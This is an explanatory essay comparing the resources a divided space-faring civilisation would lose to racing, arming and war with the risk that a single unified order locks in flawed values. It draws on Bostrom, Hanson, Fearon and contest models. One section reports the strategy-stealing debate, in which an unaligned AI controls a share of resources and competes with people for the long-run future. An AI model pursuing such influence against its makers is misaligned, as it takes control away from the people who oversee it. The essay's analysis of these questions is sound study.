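# Conflict Savings from Unification and the Risk of Locking In Flawed Values

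## What is being weighed against what?

Longtermist philosophers study how present choices could affect the very distant future. They take seriously the possibility that a civilisation starting from Earth will eventually settle other stars and galaxies. Broadly, such a civilisation could be divided among many independent powers with no authority above them to resolve their disputes, or it could have one authority that resolves disputes everywhere.

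Independent powers would probably spend part of their resources on racing each other to new territory, on weapons, and occasionally on war. A single authority could avoid that loss. But if it held mistaken values or served a narrow faction, the mistake would spread everywhere, and no outsider would remain to correct it. The simplest common unit for comparing the two losses is a fraction of everything the civilisation could ever use.

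### The cosmic endowment

That total is the *cosmic endowment*, all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) wrote of "our great common endowment of negentropy", meaning energy that is still in a usable state. Stars burn it off whether or not anyone benefits. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, at about 10^13. At ten billion people per star, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at once, even if everyone stays biological.

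The supercluster is a tiny part of the whole. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies that are far enough away recede too fast for anything launched today to catch them. *A Map of the Universe* puts the present limit at a redshift of 1.69 (redshift is the stretching of light by the expansion, used as a measure of distance). It estimates that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10^21 stars in total, roughly a thirtieth of the number in the observable universe. Even a "modest share" of the endowment, such as five percent of those stars, is 10^20 stars, or ten million Virgo Superclusters on Bostrom's count.

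Distance also limits what kind of rule is possible. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, a 2022 paper, treats travel and messages as drawing on the same limited reach, because space keeps expanding while a ship or signal is under way. If ships fly at close to the speed of light, a colony must lie within half the maximum distance to get even one message back to the home galaxy. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so colonies in the other seven-eighths could never report home. An authority over the whole endowment therefore couldn't govern by receiving reports from its colonies and sending out orders. Its rules would have to travel with the settlers, so somebody would have to decide most of them before departure.

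### One order or many

A single authority is usually called a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

The definition of a singleton covers more than world governments. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it and it enforced itself, for instance by requiring its followers to favour one another. Bostrom allows for a singleton that contains an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, or one that does little except guarantee security in the background.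 A government of Earth alone would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. In what follows, *unified order* means the same as singleton, and a *divided order* is one in which several independent powers hold parts of the endowment with no authority above them.

In a hypothetical divided order, a dozen powers leave the Solar System at about the same time. Each burns extra fuel to reach the next galaxy before its neighbours, arms its borders, and keeps a reserve of energy solely to deter attack. Together, these measures use a twentieth of the powers' resources. Each power uses the rest for whatever it cares about, so one fills its galaxies with cities and another with monasteries.

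A federation could divide up the galaxies before the first ship leaves. Its ships could then travel at whatever speed wastes the least, its members would need no weapons against each other, and every ship would carry the same charter. Nearly all the resources would go to good use if the charter were sound, but if it classed conscious software as property, the error would recur in every galaxy that runs on digital labour.

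The twentieth that the dozen powers lose is *conflict waste* (*w*), the fraction of the endowment that a divided order loses to racing, arming, deterrence and war. *w* is an average over possible outcomes, so a 2% chance of a war that destroyed everything would add about two percentage points to it.

Two of the problems that Bostrom thinks a singleton could solve involve the loss of resources. Arms races can end in ruin, and they consume a lot of resources even when no war follows. A race to colonise space could burn up the resources that the racers are competing for, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. Bostrom's other two problems concern what happens to the resources that survive. One power might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm or dispossess everyone else, or competition might select for ways of life that nobody wants. A singleton could prevent the latter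 by changing which ways of life bring an advantage.

Bostrom's list of dangers is shorter, and the main one is that a singleton could go bad. States can too, but "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad." In a divided world, a state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system has neighbours. They may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, pass on their inventions, or show its people that life could be better. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this. Bostrom adds that some singletons would impose a heavy burden of extra bureaucracy, possibly larger than the gains from coordination, and that creating one by force among powerful rivals could be dangerous. He doesn't quantify these dangers, and he thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will end up as a singleton anyway.

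### Lock-in

The worry is *lock-in*, a point after which some important feature of the long-term future is very unlikely to change. A bad government that falls after fifty years matters little on this scale. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) defines lock-in more exactly, using the uncertainty of a hypothetical observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. Before lock-in, this observer would still be unsure how the feature will turn out in the long run. Afterwards, far fewer outcomes still have more than a trivial probability.

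The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are almost impossible to change. Forethought avoids that wording because it raises the question of who could make the change, which is hard to answer for beings designed not to want it. Forethought admits that its newer definition has a drawback, which is that it groups a rash decision to freeze today's best guess with a thoughtful society that remains open to argument but has reflected so much that it probably won't change its mind.

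The kind of lock-in that matters most here is *global value lock-in*, in which all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller range than was possible before, and none is likely to leave that range. Forethought counts a case as important if it lasts millions of years, even if something such as contact with aliens eventually ends it. Its main claim is that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any human task at least as well and as cheaply as people can) would make such lock-in technically feasible.

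People might reasonably want some kinds of lock-in, such as making some basic rights permanent or building institutions that resist every source of change except voting and moral reflection. In *flawed lock-in*, the fixed values are mistaken or serve only a narrow faction, and *p* is the probability of this happening under a unified order.

Division can also become permanent. Forethought's example of a lock-in event is a set of independent groups that send out colonisation waves in different directions until global coordination is no longer possible. A civilisation that starts out divided may therefore keep its variety of values but lose the chance ever to stop the waste. A well-meaning unified order could at least hand power back to its regions while they were still within reach.

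### The argument that lock-in risk dominates

Someone who thinks the danger of a bad singleton outweighs the savings needs four premises:

1. Conflict wastes only a modest share of the endowment.
2. A flawed lock-in loses nearly everything the endowment could have been worth.
3. A unified order is not very unlikely to lock in flawed values.
4. A divided order largely escapes that loss.

If all four hold, unification stakes nearly everything to save a little. The later sections test these premises.

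The reasoning resembles a well-known argument in *Astronomical Waste* that a small chance of losing everything outweighs a certain loss that sounds huge. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in colonising the supercluster forgoes an enormous number of possible lives, but argued that safety should still take priority over speed. Because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing the risk of never colonising by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years (1% of a billion).

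The resemblance is limited because the losses differ greatly in size. A delay of fifty years out of a billion loses one part in twenty million, so almost any change in existential risk will outweigh it. Conflict waste of 5% would be a million times larger. Since 5% is in the same range as the probabilities people give for a bad world government, the answer depends on the actual numbers.

The economist Bryan Caplan has supplied one of them. In a book chapter that he quotes on Econlib (2008), he put the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand or more, at 5%. He warned those who want to unite the world against catastrophes that "unification itself is the greater threat", which is about as close as anyone comes to stating the claim that lock-in dominates. (He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over it.)

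Caplan's 5% is the chance that a totalitarian world government arises at all, so it must be adjusted to estimate *p*, the chance of a flaw *given* a unified order. If there is a 50% chance of any world government in that period, 5% overall implies a 10% chance that a world government, if one arises, is totalitarian. Flaws much milder than totalitarianism also count toward *p*, which raises the estimate. But a regime could last a thousand years and still fall long before it had shaped the rest of the endowment, which lowers it.

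Caplan also offers a mechanism to support the fourth premise. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime's survival depends on succession, because each generation of leaders has to hand over to people who still believe. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must either expose those future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals. Under a world government, the regime would have no rivals, so it could shut out foreign ideas and stagnate without falling behind anyone.

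The main support for the second premise comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025). It imagines a future of a hundred billion happy, free people with no war and hardly any suffering, and lists ways this future could still miss most of what was achievable. For example, its people might wrongly treat digital minds as mere tools, or settle one planet when they could have settled a galaxy. People can fail to notice such a flaw in their own society. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most past societies lived with slavery or the subjugation of women, often without seeing that these were wrong.

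The stronger the evidence for the second premise, the harder it is to believe the fourth. If a single unnoticed flaw can ruin a free and peaceful world, it can ruin each of a dozen independent powers just as easily. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why the powers in a divided order would avoid or repair flaws that a unified order would not. Neighbours may help with stagnation and tyranny, but it is less clear that they would help with an error they all share.

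Competition may also create flaws of its own. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes an *evolutionary future*, in which competition drives the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farmland supported more people, and over thousands of years the farmers took the land. Assadi names three things that could each prevent this from happening again on a larger scale: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong *defensive advantage*, in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Without strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, then, a divided world might not be free to keep its values.

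The third premise also needs a caution. Even if good futures are a narrow target, it doesn't follow that a unified order will probably miss it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes this point with an analogy to aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because designers aimed for them. Whether a unified order would aim for good values is a separate question.

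### The comparison as a formula

A search found no author who makes the whole comparison with numbers, though one may exist. Bostrom weighs both sides in words. Caplan's post gives a probability for totalitarianism but no figure for the waste from conflict. Assadi gives a formula only for a lower limit on the probability of an evolutionary future. It multiplies the chance that there is no world government by the chance that coordination then fails and the chance that no defensive advantage exists either. Assadi assigns no numbers to these chances and leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

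The formula below, and all the arithmetic that follows from it, is therefore this reference's own. A good unified order with no internal costs has value 1, and extinction has value 0. Unification is better in expectation if

(1 − *u*) × [(1 − *p*) + *p* × *r*] > (1 − *w*) × *q*

The left side is the unified order, which has good values with probability 1 − *p* and is then worth 1, or locks in flawed values with probability *p* and is then worth *r*. It uses a share *u* of its resources to police and administer itself, which covers Bostrom's point about bureaucracy. The right side is the divided order, which keeps 1 − *w* of the endowment after conflict and gets value *q* from each unit it keeps. Bad distribution and unwanted evolution, the other two problems on Bostrom's list, lower *q*. The formula leaves out the risks of creating a unified order.

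It also assumes a *linear view* of value, in which doubling the resources that are used well makes the future twice as good. On a *bounded view*, the future's value has an upper limit, so further resources eventually add little.

The simplest case sets *u* = 0 and *q* = 1, so that the unified order polices itself for free and the divided order uses everything it keeps perfectly. The condition shrinks to 1 − *p* + *p* × *r* > 1 − *w*, which rearranges to *p* × (1 − *r*) < *w*. In words, unification is worth it if the chance of a flaw times the size of the resulting loss is smaller than the waste it saves. The *break-even probability*, at which the two orders are equally good, is

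*p\** = *w* / (1 − *r*)

The table works this out for conflict waste of 5%, a figure chosen purely for illustration.

| What the case assumes | *r* | *q* | *u* | Break-even *p\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed lock-in is as bad as extinction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Flawed lock-in keeps half the value | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Flawed lock-in is as bad as a good future is good | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% |
| As in the first row, but self-policing costs 3% | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 2.1% |
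| As in the first row, but the divided order gets 70% of the value from what it keeps | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 33.5% |

The negative value of *r* allows for futures that are worse than no future. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a perpetual dystopia as possibly worse than extinction. But changing *r* from 0.5 to −1 only lowers the break-even point from 10% to 2.5%.

Self-policing can decide the comparison when it uses up nearly as much as the waste it replaces. At *u* = 5%, unification saves nothing, so any chance of a flaw that loses value makes division the better option.

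The last row shows the largest change. With *q* = 0.7, the divided order is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. A unified order with no other losses can therefore run a risk of up to 33.5% of losing everything and still be worth at least as much. The 5% saved on conflict is now only a small part of the case for unification, which rests mostly on the claim that a divided order would make poor use of what it keeps. Anyone who holds that lock-in dominates must therefore assume, at least implicitly, that *q* is fairly high.

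How high depends on how often the separate powers would go wrong. Suppose a unified order has a 20% chance of a flaw that loses everything, and each power in a divided order has the same 20% chance. On the linear view, the unified order is worth 0.8. The divided order is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, however many powers it contains, because flaws ruin the same fraction of the total on average whether there is one power or ten. Spreading the risk makes both total ruin and complete success less likely. For the divided order to be worth more, each power's chance of a flaw would have to be below about 16%.

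A bounded view changes this. If one well-run tenth of the endowment were already enough for a nearly best future, and ten powers each had an independent 20% risk of failing, all ten would fail in only about one case in ten million. But independence is a generous assumption, because the powers would all start from the same planet and inherit much of the same moral outlook.

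## How much would a race to claim the cosmos burn?

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) is the best-known account of how a race to claim space could use up the resources at stake. It does not estimate what fraction would be lost, though its title suggests that an uncontrolled race would destroy most of them. The fraction depends on speed, distance and fuel, and simple physics can provide part of the answer.

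### Hanson's wildfire

Hanson asked how colonists would behave far from home, after a very long expansion. He pictures space as a desert dotted with *oases*, such as stars. A *seed* lands at an oasis and uses local resources to grow into a colony, which then launches new seeds towards oases further out. Many seeds die on the way, for instance by hitting dust. Colonists can make them faster or tougher, but this takes more resources.

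The model depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to the first seed that lands there. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially hard against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is that colonies want different things and can pursue them without anyone's permission, as in a divided order.

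Selection then determines who lives at the frontier. A colony that lingers, or spends its resources on comforts, launches its seeds late and finds the good oases taken. After enough generations, everyone at the frontier descends from colonists who moved outward as fast as they could sustain. This happens even if the first settlers didn't care about racing, because slower lineages fall behind.

The mathematics shows why the race uses up so much of what a frontier colony produces. Suppose a colony that has grown for a time *s* has resources *R*(*s*) to spend on seeds. Each seed costs *C* to launch, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the flight. On average, the colony then founds

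*G* = *R*(*s*) / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies. If *G* were 2 at the frontier, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little further, accept the extra losses, and pull ahead while their numbers still grew. They would become the new frontier. This can continue until *G* falls to 1, when colonists have no surplus growth left to trade for speed. Of all the seeds that a frontier colony launches, on average only one founds a new colony.

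Suppose that a trillion ordinary seeds must set out for one to arrive. If the risk per light-year is constant, making the seeds twice as tough reduces the number needed to its square root, a million. Frontier colonists would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on each tough seed. They might launch a few resource-intensive seeds instead of a vast number of ordinary ones, but either way they would spend their whole budget on getting one seed to the next oasis.

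Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Frontier colonists want only resources that support fast growth, and they leave once local growth slows. Capturing most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass may take too long to be worthwhile for them.

Hanson uses this to argue that alien colonists could have passed through our region long ago without leaving obvious traces. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than one percent of each star's light. His explanation works only if the race spares most of the starlight and most of the stars' mass, which make up a large part of what a patient civilisation would want to use. So even on his account, the resources that survive the race could be worth far more than those it burns.

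Slower colonists might later use what the first wave skipped, but Hanson points out that a second wave moving at well under 79% of the first wave's speed would reach well under half the volume (0.79 cubed is about 0.49).

### Colonists who stay behind

Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* described life in such an expansion a million years from now. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. He assumed, among other things, that technology has stopped improving much, that neighbouring oases gain little by pooling their resources, and that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage. Much of the case for a wasteful race depends on this last assumption, which forces colonists to stop often to refuel as they advance.

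Most colonists eventually fall behind the leading edge, and those only slightly behind take long gambles to catch up. Hanson doesn't expect the settled region to end up full of failed seeds and abandoned colonies, as it would if everyone far behind also put everything into the chase. A lineage can divert a tiny fraction of its resources to settlers who stay put and still remain competitive at the frontier for a long time. If a few people stayed at every oasis, all the oases would soon be well developed. Even if settlers stayed at only a few, they could resettle the rest a little later.

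Selection at the frontier only weakly disfavors staying put. Under Hanson's assumptions, seizing a settled oasis would take more resources than it yields, so the early stayers keep what they have. The long-run owners of a region are therefore the groups that reached it in the first wave and left someone behind to live there.

He also sets a rough deadline for preventing the race. While the region around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, richer and more advanced expeditions can overtake anyone who leaves early and breaks the rules. Once growth slows, fast-moving colonists can get so far ahead that no threat or reward from the centre will reach them in time. A unified order would have to exist before then to avoid the waste.

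The stayers in Hanson's chapter arise more or less by accident, since he calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary", but colonists could also plan to stay from the start. Suppose two civilisations begin expanding from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The builders want to fill the galaxies with people leading good lives, and the spreaders want only to spread. The builders need not lose, even though the spreaders devote no resources to welfare, because the builders can do exactly what the spreaders do until they have claimed the most distant galaxies in reach, and only then start building.

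The plan would slow them very little. A self-copying probe already has to carry factories, fuel, astronomical data and an enormous technical library. Instructions to build something worthwhile at the end might add a billionth to the library, which is a small part of the probe's mass. They could be as short as an order to obey later messages sent from behind. If this slowed the probe by a trillionth, then over ten billion light-years it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind, or about four days. Stray dust and the uneven spacing of stars would make a bigger difference. The builders' purpose could also survive the journey, because digital copies can carry error-correcting codes that make harmful mutations extremely rare.

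The reachable universe is finite, so the race ends while the builders' handicap is still negligible. In an endless universe, even a speed handicap of one trillionth would eventually be too much. After a trillion trillion light-years, the builders would trail by a trillion light-years, and the spreaders would have surrounded them long before then.

The race's eventual end also affects how much fuel is worth burning. Early on, a colony behind the frontier might take apart a whole planetary system to build huge multi-stage rockets with a minute chance of catching up. Builders would sometimes do this too, if it secured enough extra territory. As the reachable universe fills up, each unit of fuel wins less territory, and in the last galaxies it wins none. Builders would cut back well before then, but colonists who valued the chase for its own sake might keep burning fuel.

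Hanson has accepted this reply, agreeing that whoever controls a large part of the early frontier can end up with a large part of the unburned resources, provided they first compete as hard as everyone else and wait to use each oasis until it has fallen too far behind to affect the race. He adds that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. That is a serious obstacle for human settlers, who would have to hold to a plan over millions of years, but less of one for machines designed to be patient.

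Still, the reply is better evidence that builders can keep their share than that little gets wasted. Builders who match the spreaders' speed must also burn as much fuel, at least while there is still space to claim. How much of the endowment this uses up depends on how much extra fuel it takes to go faster.

### What speed costs

A recent dispute about how much such a race would waste grew out of AI safety. *The strategy-stealing assumption* considers a world where people control 99% of the resources and an unaligned AI (one whose goals its makers did not intend) controls the other 1%. The assumption is that whatever the AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, people can do something similar with their own resources. If so, people might expect to end up with 99% of the universe. The argument is straightforward when the total to be shared is fixed, so that one side's loss is the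 other's gain.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, challenged this in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, an online discussion from 2026. Citing Hanson, he argued that space settlement looks more like a tragedy of the commons, because each side can claim more by burning more resources. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this was possible but pretty unlikely. He believed that a very small fraction of resources could send an absurd number of probes at close to maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help. He acknowledged that he had no firm basis for this and might be totally wrong.

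Dai replied that the energy needed to accelerate a ship rises without limit as the ship approaches the speed of light (*c*). Another participant answered that beyond a certain number of nines, speeding up from 0.99…9*c* to 0.99…99*c* surely gives no meaningful advantage. Using matter to accelerate ships also takes time, and by the time colonies between the origin and the frontier have done it, the frontier may have moved far away. Dai conceded that the point about energy had not settled the matter.

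We can easily check the physics for a journey of a billion light-years if we ignore the expansion of space. The energies below are multiples of the payload's rest energy (its mass times *c*²). The last column assumes that the ship carries its own fuel for stopping and has a perfect engine that turns all of it into a beam of light.

| Speed | Arrival after a light signal | Kinetic energy of the payload | Launch energy with braking fuel aboard |
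|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 111 million years | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.99*c* | 10.1 million years | 6.1 | 86 |
| 0.999*c* | 1.0 million years | 21 | 955 |
| 0.9999*c* | 0.1 million years | 70 | 9,860 |

Over a distance of a billion light-years, a ship at 0.999*c* arrives about 9 million years before one at 0.99*c* and needs about 3.5 times the kinetic energy per unit of mass. If both ships carry fuel for braking, the faster one needs about 11 times the launch energy. Going to 0.9999*c* saves only another 0.9 million years and multiplies the energy again by similar factors. However much energy a rival uses, it can't beat the 0.999*c* ship by more than about a million years, because even light would arrive only that much earlier.

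Arriving nine million years earlier shortens the journey by less than one percent, but it could easily decide who owns the destination. A galaxy like the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so the earlier arrivals would have time to spread through all of it before the later ship appeared. If the first to arrive takes everything, that lead is worth a whole galaxy, and both sides have a reason to spend resources to keep adding nines to their speed.

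Rivals could keep racing for a long time before they used up a noticeable share of the resources at stake. *Eternity in Six Hours*, by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, estimates what it would take to launch a probe from the Solar System to every reachable galaxy, and concludes that one star system has enough material and energy. The six hours in the title is a representative figure for how long the launches would take. Even the paper's most pessimistic figure, about eleven thousand years, is around a millionth of the Sun's lifetime.

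A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Assuming a hundred billion stars per galaxy, the 2 × 10^21 stars within reach make up 20 billion galaxies. Sending a one-tonne ship to each galaxy at 0.99*c* takes about 10^31 joules of kinetic energy, which the Sun puts out in eight hours. At 0.9999*c*, with braking fuel aboard, the total is about 18 months of the Sun's output, and the Sun should last roughly another five billion years.

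At the extreme, rivals might use the Sun's entire lifetime output, about 10^44 joules, to send one tonne a billion light-years. With a perfect engine, it would arrive about 25 billionths of a second after a light signal. Long before anyone reached such speeds, random delays from dust and launch timing would far exceed the time gained by going faster, so rivals would have little reason to use more energy.

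Real engines would waste much of their energy, and heavier payloads would need more of it. Shielding against dust would also add to the energy needed, though it would discourage the highest speeds. These corrections would have to multiply the energy needed by around a billion before launches used up most of even one star, so Greenblatt's guess looks right as far as speed is concerned.

### The two-galaxy contest

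Dai next argued that a power could send more colony ships, with warships to escort them, instead of faster ones. He also questioned whether anyone could settle the whole reachable universe directly from home. Ships might only be competitive over, say, ten times the average distance between neighbouring galaxies. Each new colony would then have new targets within range and could burn its own stars to claim them.

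He put his intuition into a toy model. Two players each own half of Galaxy 1 and compete for Galaxy 2, which is the same size. Each burns some amount *c* of what it owns (here *c* means effort, not the speed of light) and wins a share of Galaxy 2 in proportion to its spending. Player A ends up with

*U* = (0.5 − *c*A) + *c*A / (*c*A + *c*B)

The first part is what A has left at home and the second is what it wins. A should keep spending until one more unit of fuel wins one more unit of territory, which happens when *c*B / (*c*A + *c*B)² = 1. Because the players are identical, they spend the same amount, so 1/(4*c*) = 1 and *c* = 0.25. Each burns half of its home territory, and together they burn half a galaxy out of two, a quarter of all resources.

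Neither gains anything from the burning. They still split Galaxy 2 evenly, but finish with 0.75 each instead of the 1 each they would have had without it. Greenblatt expects real powers to notice this and make a deal, since he thinks few of them will value expansion for its own sake. Dai doubts that a deal would be fair to the more cautious side, because a party that can credibly threaten destruction can extract concessions (a problem of war and deterrence).

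The share burned depends heavily on the number of players and the size of the frontier. If *n* equal players share a home of size 1 and compete for a frontier of size *V*, they burn *V*(*n* − 1)/*n* in total, or the entire home if that is smaller. Ten players who share one galaxy and compete for another burn 0.9 of a galaxy, which is 45% of the total. Two players competing for a frontier ten times the size of their home would burn more than the home if they could. They burn all of it, which is 9% of the home and frontier combined.

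In one round of expansion, then, a bigger prize can mean a smaller proportional loss, because players can burn only what they already own. The number of rounds therefore matters a lot. Suppose a sphere of space holds 1,000 units of resources, with a home region of one unit at its centre. Players can reach the edge either in a single jump or through nine successive shells of equal thickness, and at each step they can burn whatever they have already won.

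| Contest | Players | Share of all resources burned |
|---|---|---|
| Home and an equal frontier, one round | 2 | 25% |
| Home and an equal frontier, one round | 10 | 45% |
| Frontier ten times the home, one round | 2 | 9% |
| The whole sphere in a single jump | 2 or 10 | 0.1% |
| The sphere in nine rounds | 2 | 49% |
| The sphere in nine rounds | 10 | 73% |

Both ways of settling the sphere involve the same prize and the same rule for dividing it. In the single jump, the players burn only their home. In nine rounds, they burn resources from each shell to compete for the next, and only the outermost shell, which holds 27% of the resources, is safe because nothing lies beyond it. With hundreds of short rounds, the outermost shell is very thin, and the loss approaches 50% for two players and 90% for ten.

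So a lot depends on how far a ship can usefully travel before it has to stop. Hanson's colonists stop often because long voyages kill too many seeds. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly to their target galaxies, which allows a single round between galaxies, though several powers might still compete for stars within each galaxy. Dai's suggested limit lies between the two, closer to Hanson's. His limit of ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies is tens of millions of light-years, while the reachable region extends for more than ten billion, so his colonists would need hundreds of rounds.

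This distinction is less clear for a ship that gathers fuel as it flies, because it could burn resources all along its route without settling anywhere. But it would have to bring the gathered matter up to its own speed, which takes a lot of energy when the ship is already close to the speed of light. Detours to pass near rich sources of fuel could also take more time than the fuel saved. It's unclear whether such ships would be faster than simpler ones.

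The loss also depends on how strongly outspending a rival raises a player's share. Economists call models like Dai's *contest models* and call this effect *decisiveness*, written *m*. A's share is *c*A^*m* / (*c*A^*m* + *c*B^*m*). Dai's model sets *m* at 1, so a player that spends twice as much as its rival gets twice as much territory. In his two-galaxy case the loss is proportional to *m*, so it falls from 25% to 2.5% if *m* is 0.1. If the slightest advantage in spending won all the territory, the players would burn all of Galaxy 1, or half the total.

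Greenblatt in effect holds that decisiveness is close to zero once everyone has sent fast probes that use few resources. That seems reasonable if the first probe to land can defend what it claims. Dai's position is more plausible if several fleets tend to arrive at about the same time, since the largest might then win. Neither offered evidence about how such encounters would go, and it's hard to see where any could come from yet.

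The contest model also assumes that a colony can burn everything it owns in time for the next round. Stars release their energy slowly. A colony that captured all the light of a Sun-like star for a million years before launching its ships would have used about a ten-thousandth of what the star will ever give off. If colonies could burn no more than that, the loss in the nine-round contest would fall below a hundredth of a percent, even with ten players. To burn a large share, they would need a way to turn a star's mass into energy quickly. Dai mentions feeding it into small black holes, which physicists expect to radiate their mass away. The case for a very wasteful race depends on some such method, and no one knows whether engineers could make one work on the scale of a star.

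## How much would war and deterrence cost once space is settled?

Once no empty territory is left to claim, every power has neighbours who might want what it owns or fear that it wants what they own. A divided order could lose resources in wars and in the weapons it keeps to prevent them. It could also lose everything at once if somebody started a catastrophe that no one survived.

### Why rational powers might fight

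Because war destroys things, both sides would have done better to accept its final result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) built a theory around the question of what stops sides that think ahead from finding a deal beforehand.

In his example, two players must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

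More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of whatever is in dispute. If neither side likes or dislikes risk itself, A prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *c*A to war, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *c*B. The settlements between those two numbers form the *bargaining range*, which widens as the costs of war rise.

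So the lack of a ruler doesn't by itself explain war. Many theorists had held that wars happen because no authority exists to prevent them. Fearon replied that this explains why states are free to fight, but not why they fail to reach a peaceful settlement. A divided order has no ruler by definition, but its members might still fight very rarely.

Private information can prevent a settlement. If both players in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split can satisfy both. Two rational players with the same evidence would agree on the odds, so at least one must know something the other doesn't, perhaps about its weapons or its people's willingness to fight. Telling the other side this may not help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

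This could be a serious problem in settled space, where news from a neighbour a thousand light-years away is a thousand years old. But if technology eventually stops improving much, as Hanson assumes, news about weapons would stay accurate far longer than it does today.

A *commitment problem* can also block a settlement. Both sides may prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later have a reason to break it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several such cases to large, rapid shifts in power.

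Suppose two powers are evenly matched today. If they fight, each loses the equivalent of 10% of everything in dispute, and the winner keeps all of it permanently. One power expects its chance of winning to fall to 20% within a century. If it fights now, it gets 40% on average (50% minus the 10% loss). If it waits, it must accept whatever its stronger rival offers later, and a rival that can expect 70% from fighting won't offer more than 30%. The rival would promise half today, but nothing would force it to keep that promise, so the declining power attacks. If its chance of winning were only going to fall to 35%, it might get as much as 45% by waiting, and peace could hold.

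Shifts this large seem most likely early, while colonies are still multiplying and technology is still improving. Fearon similarly found, in a draft paper on arms races, that a sudden departure from the expected build-up carries more risk of conflict the earlier it comes. Old, fully developed powers with the same technology would have less to fear from each other's growth.

Fearon was less persuaded that indivisible stakes cause wars, because rivals can usually add payments or link one issue to another. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argued that some deals are better than war even when the stakes can't be divided. Galaxies are easy to divide in any case. It would be harder to buy off a power that couldn't tolerate what its neighbour did at home, such as torturing digital minds.

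### What an armed peace costs

A power that never fights may still have to spend money on weapons forever. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Spending on deterrence makes peace less valuable to a state, which gives it less reason not to attack. Its rival then needs more arms, which makes peace less valuable to the rival too. The two states can agree to limit their arms, but only down to the level below which attacking would become worthwhile.

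Coe (2012) argued in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that peace can leave both sides worse off than war would. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes, *The Causes of War*, also list the costs of peace as a cause of war, alongside Fearon's explanations.

For example, two equal powers might each spend a fifth of their resources on weapons for as long as both exist, leaving each with 40% of the total. If a war would destroy 15% of the total and the winner would never need weapons again, each side would get 42.5% on average from fighting, more than it gets from peace. Mutual disarmament would leave each side with 50%, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm in secret.

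The long timescales of settled space make this more worrying. A war might last a few thousand years, while an armed peace could continue for billions, so even a terrible war could use up fewer resources than the weapons that prevent it. If deterrence continually takes a very large amount of resources, a divided order might therefore end with one power conquering the rest. The result would be a singleton that nobody had agreed to, with the victor's values.

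This may be uncommon, because most leaders would dislike risking everything, and a power that defeats one rival among many still has to arm against the others.

### How much would rivals spend?

Economists use *guns-versus-butter* models to study the choice between arming and producing. In *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements That Preserve the Status Quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) used one to study when nations can keep the peace without arming at all. Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas are also known for such work. The simple model below is built from first principles, so its numbers are not taken from any of these economists.

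Two equal powers each start with one unit of resources. Each spends a fraction *x* on arms and puts the rest into a common product, which they then divide according to their arms. Decisiveness (*m*) again measures how strongly outspending a rival raises one's share. Power A ends up with

*U* = [*x*A^*m* / (*x*A^*m* + *x*B^*m*)] × (2 − *x*A − *x*B)

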